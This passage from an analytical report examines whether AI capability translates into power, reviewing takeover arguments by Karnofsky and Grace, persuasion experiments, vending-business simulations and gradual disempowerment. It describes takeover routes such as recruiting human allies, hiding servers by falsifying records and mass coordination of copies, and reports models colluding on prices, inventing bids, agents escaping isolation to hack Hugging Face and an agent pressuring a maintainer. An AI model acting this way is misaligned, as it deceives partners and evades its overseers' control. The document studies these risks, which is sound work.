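An AI system that still depended on people for electricity and repairs would have a reason not to harm them that a doomsday cult lacks, unless it could finish its task before that support ended or had no goal that required it to keep running. One reader of Nielsen's talk described a catastrophe that would not require a cheap recipe. If AI systems ran enough of the world's robots and infrastructure, they could collude to deprive people of basic necessities. This scenario does not explain how AI systems would gain that much control.

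### Keys and locks

The best-known criticism of the assumption that capability brings power is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. People have become more powerful over the centuries through knowledge and tools, with much the same brains. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, believers in superintelligence assume that more capable models will be more powerful, and concentrate on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and they look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

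Their definition describes power-to. A bulldozer modifies its environment a great deal but has no power over its driver, so an AI system that is very powerful by their definition might also have no power over people.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, answers them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that intelligence is hard to compare only in close cases. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, the group says, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and we couldn't predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing this. This is a fair defence of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't support the step from intelligence to power. The group's better arguments concern how quickly people will give AI systems important work.

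In his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes general AI as an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Among other assumptions, he rejects the idea that superior calculation would bring unlimited power. But the argument that AI could overpower people doesn't depend on unlimited power. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that systems with no more than human skills could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

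The online post *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues that much human power is "keyholder" power. A billionaire is powerful because banks and companies respond to his passwords and signature, which would be worthless if other people had not built the locks they open. The post describes intelligence as the ability to get through locks without the key, which hackers call privilege escalation. It accepts that a vastly superior mind might gain power in sudden leaps, but doubts that any individual has made such a leap since people began to allocate resources by privilege.

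The comparison with other species leaves out the protections people already have. Most valuable things are protected by measures such as locked doors, bank accounts and title deeds, which chimpanzees did not have when humans overtook them. But many of these protections rely on software, which AI systems may be unusually good at breaking.

### Persuasion and the limits of prediction

One way for an AI system to get past a safeguard is to persuade someone who can let it through. A capable system can tailor its arguments to each listener and keep producing them without tiring, but it depends on the listener for attention and, above all, for whatever power that person has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on people to act in the physical world. It would have the most influence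 where power is concentrated. A dictator, for example, might further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages.

In that example, the system trades with the dictator as much as it persuades him, and he keeps his office and his guards. He could take the technology and break the agreement, unless the system had something else to offer him or threaten him with.

An AI system might cause destruction through a single conversation if the listener controlled a terrible weapon. Ruling by persuasion is harder, because people have to stay persuaded while they talk to one another, listen to the system's rivals and see how its promises turn out. Grace imagines AI systems that have no property or votes but speak so movingly that people are always tempted to hand them power. In her scenario, the main protection is that nearly everyone understands the systems' goals.

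When an AI system persuades people, the benefit does not always go to the system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that power could flow to the companies, campaigns and governments best able to deploy such systems. Even if everyone had equal access, power could flow to the companies that build and control the systems.

There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict and influence people. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has none, because people can already play it perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because small disturbances soon grow into large errors. If human behaviour is like the weather, even a far more intelligent system could not plan an elaborate scheme years ahead. Better advertisements might also make people more resistant to advertising.

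Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Some systems now out-persuade experts in text conversations, which weakens this prediction somewhat, although changing people's opinions is easier than getting them to act against their own interests. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room overall for AI to outperform people. In a contest, a system only has to be better than its opponent, and a small lead may be enough.

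### Earning money without legal standing

A system that does valuable work creates wealth, but it gains power from that wealth only if somebody pays it and it can keep the money. Grace doubts that either will normally happen. Wages motivate people to work, but an AI system needs no wages to do what its developers trained it to do, so the proceeds would go to its owners. The system might still gain a little influence while doing this work, for instance by writing advertisements that satisfy the client and also slightly favour its own aims.

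The law strengthens this obstacle. An AI system is ordinarily someone's property or a service someone supplies. It can't own a building, sue a customer who refuses to pay, or stand for office. Grace concludes that without the legal rights people have, AI systems may be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names so that these transactions looked like ordinary human business. The systems could also pose as customers themselves, since cloud companies don't usually ask customers to appear in person.

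These methods would let a system use property, but the ally would be the legal owner. If he kept the money, the system could not sue him, and would have to enforce the agreement by promising further profits or making threats. Drug traffickers enforce their agreements in much the same way, and some become very rich, but the business is violent and unreliable, and they lose a good deal to partners who cheat them. Lack of legal standing would seriously handicap a system trying to rule openly, but would hardly hinder one whose plan required only a single rented laboratory for a few months.

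Companies are a useful comparison because they do have legal standing. Grace rewrites the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, they can do things far beyond any individual, and they seek power. The argument therefore implies that they will take control of the future, yet other organised groups have so far kept them more or less in check. A defender of the argument can reply that corporations consist of people, who may refuse orders or talk to the press. Grace accepts that this could be the relevant difference, but says the argument would then have to include it. A company with an AI workforce, whose directors signed whatever an AI system gave them, would have a corporation's legal rights but no workers who might resign.

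Grace also questions the assumption that greater intelligence must eventually outweigh greater resources. As an illustration, suppose one side has 100 times the wealth of the other and increases it by 5 per cent a year. The poorer but more intelligent side would need about 99 years to catch up if its wealth grew by 10 per cent a year, or about 13 years if it grew by 50 per cent. So the outcome depends on how much faster intelligence makes wealth grow, and on whether the richer side lets that growth continue.

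### New technology and the time experiments take

New technology could give an AI system power without anyone's permission, but few people have invented much alone. Grace illustrates how much people depend on shared knowledge by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a modern American of average intelligence who can order drinks from across the ocean.

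Grace thinks an AI system would probably use this knowledge better than people do, but being slightly cleverer than any human wouldn't put it ahead of human society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Besides ideas, it needed factories, materials and a government willing to pay. A recipe for ruin would be dangerous because it would need so few of these resources.

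Experiments also take time. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned board games in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Developers could put more cars on the road only after showing that the earlier ones were safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in medicine and economic policy, where learning something new may require experimenting on people.

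The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars took so long because current AI systems learn inefficiently from data. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and says future systems may need much less data than current ones. It adds that an efficient learner might discover a lot about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations ChatGPT has each day.

A system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer experiments, but it couldn't make any one of them run faster. Finding out whether patients are alive five years after a treatment, for example, takes five years. Conversations are also poor evidence of what people would do in a situation that has never arisen, such as a machine ordering them to fire on a crowd. By contrast, a system can practise breaking into computers as many times as needed, using copies of the software.

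### Many copies on other people's hardware

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He avoids the problem of the lone genius by assuming a very large number of systems. He assumes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 calculations per second to run. The 10^30 calculations used in training could run one copy for 10^30/10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so its developer could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each.

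The copies of the AI system would number more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and would equal between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more chips, and do research on running more copies per chip. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. He thinks we would worry about those people even though they had no bodies here.

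The calculation shows that superhuman skill is not necessary for great power. But Karnofsky explicitly assumes that AI systems all over the world coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for another essay. Grace points out that the outcome depends on how much of the total cognitive labour the systems direct at their own goals. If 1 per cent of 300 million copies turned against people, there would be 3 million rebels, but the other 297 million would still be working for their owners, and some of these could be looking for the rebels. The rebels would have the advantage of numbers only if most copies defected. Mass defection is less far-fetched for AI systems than for people, because copies of one model share the same faults.

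The copies would also run on chips that belong to somebody else. Karnofsky agrees that the threat of being unplugged would make a takeover harder. If people noticed the danger, they could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The systems would therefore need a safe base. They might get one through human allies, by making a deal with a government, or by falsifying a company's records so that its servers appeared to be doing normal work. A base that grew strong enough might deter an attack, as many small countries do.

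Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative and offers them as examples of how a takeover might work. Each depends on people helping the AI or being negligent. A more capable AI would find it easier to identify greedy allies or careless companies, and many exist, but a plan that needs several people to keep quiet for years can fail if any one of them talks.

Running only a few human-level systems would not clearly be safer, because the world would then be full of chips that could run more copies, and a system that escaped would have little competition for them. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". People who own the chips have power over a system only if they know what is running on them.

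### Opponents with AI of their own

Because defenders will also have AI, Grace compares AI agents with people who use the best AI tools available, not with people as they are today. An AI agent that produced pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but barely faster than one who had the image generators of 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage in rapid exchanges, where switching between a person and a tool wastes time, but this delay matters little for a large decision that takes weeks.

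A reader objected that if AI systems are better than people, two AI systems will beat a person working with one. Chess supports this objection, since even a grandmaster now adds little to a strong engine. But Grace's argument doesn't require people to stay ahead. If tools keep the gap between people and AI systems small, people will lose control more slowly, and governments will have time to respond, for instance by subsidising human involvement.

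The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists abilities that researchers think could together allow AI systems to undermine human control, including persuasion and the development of better AI. It found no consensus on which combinations would be enough. It also notes that AI systems would need greater abilities if oversight improved, and that some progress in AI could help improve oversight. No particular test score can therefore mark the point at which AI systems become able to take over.

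Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between companies and governments would help. If the AI systems on every side cooperated against people, a government that used AI to guard its networks would be relying on systems that were working against it. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of all AI systems relative to that of all people. He and Grace therefore disagree less about capability than about whether the defenders' AI systems would be loyal, which people can't yet check reliably.

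Loyal defenders would protect people better from being ruled than from being destroyed. A ruler has to keep defeating opponents to stay in power, whereas an attack with a highly destructive weapon might need to succeed only once. Nielsen adds that even a simple weapon can be very hard to defend against.

### Power that people hand over

These obstacles matter little if people give AI systems power voluntarily. In that case, people hand over passwords, budgets and the right to make decisions because the systems are capable. Patel's point that power rests on authority and trust doesn't rule this out, because the system then has both.

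Nielsen thinks history shows that people will hand over a lot of power to machines. They already trust guided missiles and trading algorithms, and such algorithms contributed to a crash in 2010 that wiped more than a trillion dollars off share prices in 36 minutes. He also cites Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike if the country's leaders were dead. This example is weaker than he suggests, because by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Missiles and trading programs also work within narrow limits that people have set.

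Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to hand over decisions with serious consequences to AI. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Caution seems sensible, given that a widely sold tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Grace also expects delay, because relying on an AI system is risky as long as people can't verify its goals, even if the system is trustworthy.

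According to the AI Futures Project, the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted, the most important being AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Another study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the group notes that this mostly happened without any decision by their hospitals.

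These figures measure use, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check her treatment plan can still ignore the answer. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between recommending an action and carrying it out. But they warn that human approval offers little protection if the person lacks the time, the knowledge or a practical way to refuse. If a doctor approved every suggestion without reading it, the system would be making the decisions even though she still had the authority to make them.

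People can in principle take back what they have delegated. Nielsen finds this unrealistic, and asks whether anyone could switch off Facebook if it turned out to harm society, given how many powerful interests depend on it. But Sienicki and Sienicki regard an off switch as a real safeguard if people notice the danger in time, can find the parts responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse. A system in one data centre may meet all of these conditions, while one that is spread across many organisations, or that keeps food and medicine moving, may not meet any of them.

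Delegating decisions to AI systems could lock in a social order without violence or a plan. Each transfer might be reasonable and might save money or lives. The result would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of reversing it, which depends largely on whether they keep the means to work without the AI. A hospital that still has trained staff and a second system can switch off its AI when it starts to make mistakes, but one that has dismissed its staff would have nobody to treat patients if it used its legal right to do the same.

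## Evidence on whether capability brings power

Employers and voters had to decide how much power to give capable people long before hospitals could hand decisions to AI. Sweden has unusually good records of these decisions. For decades its armed forces tested young men before military service, so researchers can compare a man's score at about 18 with the position he reached later.

### Able people in high positions

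Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used these scores to study Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. They found that politicians were on average more intelligent than the people they represented and had been rated more highly by military psychologists as potential leaders. The difference remained after they accounted for family background.

This supports a link between ability and office, though a seat on a municipal council brings little power. The head of a large company can hire, dismiss and spend on a much greater scale. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. They combined each man's cognitive ability, height and "noncognitive" ability (qualities such as persistence and emotional stability) into one measure. The median chief executive of a large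 company was in the top 5 per cent of the population on this measure. Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability, which the usual tests of AI systems don't cover.

The executives were in the top 5 per cent for these traits, but Adams and colleagues reported in a 2014 version of the paper that the same executives were in the top 0.2 per cent for pay. For every man in the top 0.2 per cent for pay, there are 25 in the top 5 per cent for the traits. The traits accounted for less than a quarter of the difference between the executives' pay and that of the population. In the published paper, Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top.

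Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied cognitive ability alone, in 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with wages over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about one man in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for occupational prestige was similar but weaker. In its summary of the research, Linköping University (2023) adds that cognitive ability did not explain differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar professionals.

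*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to Keuschnigg and colleagues, disputes the plateau, finding that the relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top. The University of Amsterdam (2023) also points out that the original research covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden. Earnings are also only a rough guide to social power, since a successful dentist may earn more than a judge but have less authority over other people.

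Even if the plateau were undisputed, exceptional ability could still help people gain power. Keuschnigg and colleagues look at how able successful people are, as Patel did when he observed that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, whereas the argument about AI depends on how much power ability brings. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, ten of them exceptionally able, and five people run everything. If only one of the five is exceptionally able, most of the town's rulers are ordinary, which fits Patel's observation. But an exceptionally able person has a 10 per cent chance of being a ruler, while anyone else's chance is 4 in 990, or about 0.4 per cent. The exceptionally able are therefore about 25 times as likely to be rulers, even though nine of the ten are not.

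All these studies compare people with one another, and human abilities cover a narrow range. A relationship that is weak within that range may be strong far outside it. For example, differences in strength between quarrymen had little effect on how much stone a quarry produced, but nobody in 1750 could have used those differences to predict how steam engines would change quarrying.

The same studies may also overstate how much ability would help a machine. Every man in them could sign a contract, own property and stand for election. The researchers measured how much ability helps people who already have these rights, and an AI system ordinarily has none. So we can't infer from the Swedish figures whether a system far more capable than any human would gain much power or hardly any.

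### Out-persuading the experts

Persuasion is one task at which researchers can already test AI systems that outperform skilled people. It is also the skill AI systems would need to get us to pull levers for them, as Hinton claims they could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran the largest test described so far in this report. They first released their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in June 2026 and have since extended it. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

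In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win £1,000.

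| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, though this could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

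Slowing the AI down worked much better. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

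The AI's advantage in this experiment seems to have come mostly from producing more material, with little sign of a deeper understanding of people. The advantage is still real, but an advantage in speed depends on the channel of communication. Whoever runs a messaging service could reduce it by limiting how much an AI system may write, and the AI might do less well in a meeting, where it would have to take turns speaking.

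In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. This is better evidence than an opinion survey because participants gave up their own money, but the stakes were much smaller than in a decision about a vote or a house.

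In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered questions about their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. Participants who got a second £1 bonus did not give detectably more than the control group, whether an AI or a human had tried to persuade them.

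In Dahl's terms, the AI had power over the participants, because they answered and donated differently from how they otherwise would have. But it gained no authority or access. The researchers chose which side it argued for, the charity got the money, and the participants were paid volunteers who gave the AI their attention for a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuasive system may be unable to reach the people it is supposed to persuade, and that friends or doctors may have influence that no stranger can match. Most of the AI's influence wore off without anyone having to undo it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to further research whether repeated conversations would make the influence last.

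### Running a business

A ruler or a company needs cooperation for much longer than 14 minutes. A business depends on suppliers, customers and staff who have their own interests, so it is a reasonable place to look for skills that might bring economic power.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation, built by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model has to set prices, manage stock, deal with late deliveries and bargain with suppliers who may try to exploit it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

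In a later version, three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they soon began coordinating prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of what a good human might make, although competition may have reduced all three models' profits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on the test while inventing bids from suppliers, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

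Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, planned to gain power over a competitor much as Emerson's theory of dependence describes. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to turn the competitor into a wholesale customer and so dictate his prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

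These are clear examples of AI systems seeking power over others as a means to profit, as Carlsmith's argument predicts. They are much weaker evidence that the systems would gain that power. A real competitor could find another wholesaler, sue, or report the cartel to the authorities. Andon Labs also put each model in charge of its business from the start, so the simulation can't show how a model would gain that position.

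Real shops are harder to run than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first Claudius lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost to employees who had talked it into discounts, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models, in which the weeks with losses largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London.

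Anthropic changed so many things between the phases that we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more capable models. Claudius got software to track customers, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts this last rule among the most useful changes and concludes that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. Good procedures can help an average employee do decent work, and they may do the same for an average model.

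Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius because both ran on the same model. This is some evidence that copies of one model may not supervise one another well.

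Claudius had very little power of its own. It could agree a sale, but a human had to approve its purchases. When it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage, another employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, and it dropped the idea. An employee also persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that his colleagues had all voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project took back control and gave it to Cash.

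In that dispute it was the humans who used persuasion to gain influence over a machine. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* went further and manipulated a vending machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI system that controls something valuable attracts people who want it, and it won't keep its power for long if it is easy to persuade.

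Luna, an agent that also runs on Claude, was given control of much more. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, then gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna chose the goods, interviewed applicants, and hired and paid painters. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten its own policy on lateness and needed a reminder.

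Luna exercised authority when it dismissed a worker, and the dismissal changed that worker's life more than any chatbot's argument about tax policy. But Luna's authority came entirely from its owners. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's, explains that Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and handles personnel matters itself. For example, humans sort out the pay if Luna cancels a shift. The founders could presumably have reversed the dismissal that afternoon. They also owe the rent, $270,000 over three years, regardless of how well Luna manages the shop.

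Luna has managed badly. The shop had lost about $13,000 at the time of the Ukrainian report, and by September 2026, according to Slashdot, it was losing money fast. But Luna kept its budget and staff because the founders wanted to learn what an AI manager gets wrong. One of them told Observer that they were "quite sure" AI would be capable of managing. Luna therefore got its position from what people expect AI to become, much as Hobbes's able man gets power from his reputation. Ordinary employers may be less patient with losses, but some will also hand over control before they have good evidence that a system can manage well.

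### More code, few more products

AI systems have improved most at programming, so we might expect to see the effects of capability there first. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software developers who used AI. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the developers' coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

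If a team made 100 code changes for every 10 releases, and changes then rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, it would make 280 changes for every 13 releases. That is about 22 changes per release, up from 10. Some of the extra work may eventually lead to better products or make existing ones more reliable. But before code affects the public, somebody has to decide what to build, check it and release it, and users have to want it. Faster coding does little to speed up these steps, and users have limited time to try new software.

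The study measures products and downloads, so it is only indirect evidence about power. It shows how a large gain in skill can produce a small gain in effect on the outside world when other people control the later steps. An AI system that also took over checking and release decisions might remove some of these delays, but its influence on the public would still depend on users.

### Taking access without permission

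All of this evidence concerns power that people gave to AI systems or let them use. In July 2026, however, a group of OpenAI agents working on a test of hacking skills took power without permission by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

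The agents gained access through technical skill, and nobody at Hugging Face had to trust them or accept their authority. This makes it the best real case so far of capability directly bringing a kind of power. It also bears on Grace's question about how many copies of a system would act together against people's wishes. About 58 per cent of the agents in this case did. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so we can't infer that the same share would join an attempt to rule anyone. But the case shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate on something their developer never asked for.

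The agents still depended on OpenAI, which moved to contain them once it knew what they had done and later paused some of its training. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about nine days after the attack began, OpenAI's power to stop the agents was of limited use because it didn't know that it needed to. Stopping an intruder also doesn't reverse everything, because some secrets, unlike passwords, can't be changed once someone has learned them.

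The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case in which an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept its code after the maintainer had refused it. A maintainer has the right to decide what goes into a project, and the agent had no such authority. By Dahl's measure, the agent had power over the maintainer only to the extent that its pressure made acceptance more likely, and one attempt isn't enough to estimate that. Acceptance would have given the agent influence over everybody who used the software. A maintainer who noticed the problem could remove the code from later versions, but copies that users had already installed would be harder to deal with.

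The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on the institute's comparison of models. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's protective filters switched off, completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, so the testers could undo the damage by deleting the simulation.

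The stronger model gained access more than four times as often, but a single success rate can't separate skill from readiness to attempt an attack. A completed attack requires both. If Astra tried twice as often as Sol and succeeded twice as often when it tried, it would gain access four times as often. Greater skill and greater readiness have different remedies.

### What remains to be measured

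MACHIAVELLI (2023), an early attempt to score power itself, is a benchmark of text adventure games in which researchers labelled the choices that gave a player more power. The games' writers had already decided which threats and bribes would work.

None of the studies or trials described here gave models of different capability the same position among real people and then measured how much social power each gained. Swedish researchers compared people who differed in wealth, friends and luck as well as ability. Hackenburg and colleagues measured influence in separate conversations. Successful persuasion earned cash prizes for the best human persuaders and donations for a charity, but it brought the AI systems no money or position of their own. Andon Labs gave Luna a shop and staff at the outset, so Luna's authority can't be counted as a result of the experiment.

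A more informative trial could use several similar shops, each run by a different model with the same budget and permissions. The owners would be free to extend or withdraw those permissions. After a year, researchers could compare each model's earlier scores on ordinary tests with how much it controlled. They could also start a mediocre model with a large budget and an excellent one with a small budget, to find out how long the excellent model takes to overcome its disadvantage, if it ever does.

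Whether people can take power back from an AI system needs a separate test. Anthropic's overseers took control back from an imposter, but they owned the shop, and no one's living depended on it. A researcher would have to find an organisation that had relied on an AI system for years, switch the system off on an ordinary working day, and see how much of the work the staff could still do.

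## Risk arguments that begin with institutions and the people who control AI

Some arguments for existential risk begin with the power that people and institutions have over one another and how AI will change it. For example, staff who could no longer do their jobs without an AI system would have lost power, though not necessarily to the system. The company that supplied it could raise its prices, and the managers who bought it would have less to fear from a strike. These arguments don't depend on the premise that a skilled machine will gain power for itself, because employers, companies and governments already have power. But anyone making them still has to explain why a shift of power among people, or away from people in general, would be an existential catastrophe.

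### Whose power an AI system carries

When a bank's software refuses someone a loan, it isn't obvious who has power over the applicant. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) treats power over people as a relation between agents, who can exercise it in three ways. If Alice breaks Bob's arm, she directly makes his life worse. If she threatens to break it unless he hands over his employer's secrets, she changes his options. If she shows him evidence that leaking the secrets would benefit the public, she changes his beliefs and desires. Organisations already use AI in all three ways. Courts use software to help decide whom to detain before trial, copyright systems make some kinds of copying impossible, and social networks choose which posts people see.

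In most such cases the software is a tool, and the power belongs to whoever effectively controls it. According to Lazar, a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect somebody, could have acted otherwise, and isn't under another agent's effective control. Luna, the AI shop manager, doesn't meet the last condition because its owners can overrule it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably met all three until OpenAI discovered what they had done.

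Lazar also thinks that ChatGPT and Claude "seem pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, but this is less clear than he suggests. Developers decide in general what their models refuse to do, and Lazar himself says that such refusals are a way of governing users. But nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so a developer has much more control over its model's general behaviour than over any single conversation. Power over users is probably divided between the developer and the model, with the developer holding more of it as long as it can retrain or withdraw the model.

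A slight influence on each of many people can add up to a lot of power. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly divided between two candidates, and a chatbot makes each voter 0.1 percentage points more likely to choose one of them. That candidate can expect 10,000 extra votes and the rival 10,000 fewer, enough to decide the election, though hardly any voter would notice the effect. If the chatbot's owner chose which candidate to favor, the owner holds that power.

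Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, look at power between states, companies and citizens. They compare Alphabet, Google's parent company, to a country: its annual revenue of $183 billion would have made it the 54th richest by GDP. This comparison overstates Alphabet's power, because revenue includes the cost of supplies, which GDP leaves out, and a company can't levy taxes or raise an army. Their better example is from 2021, when the Australian government proposed to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Both companies could put pressure on a state because its citizens depended on them.

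Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that AI is an existential risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. AI might contribute by encouraging an arms race or by making it harder for countries to cooperate. Narrow AI with no goals of its own could do this. The claim is easy to accept, but it leaves open how much AI raises the risk.

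### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over civilization even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
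2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people's influence weakens in both respects.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to change the law.
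6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument is partly economic. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Most people can buy coffee because somebody will pay for their work, and firms sell it to them because they have money. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose their wages and firms would lose a reason to serve them.

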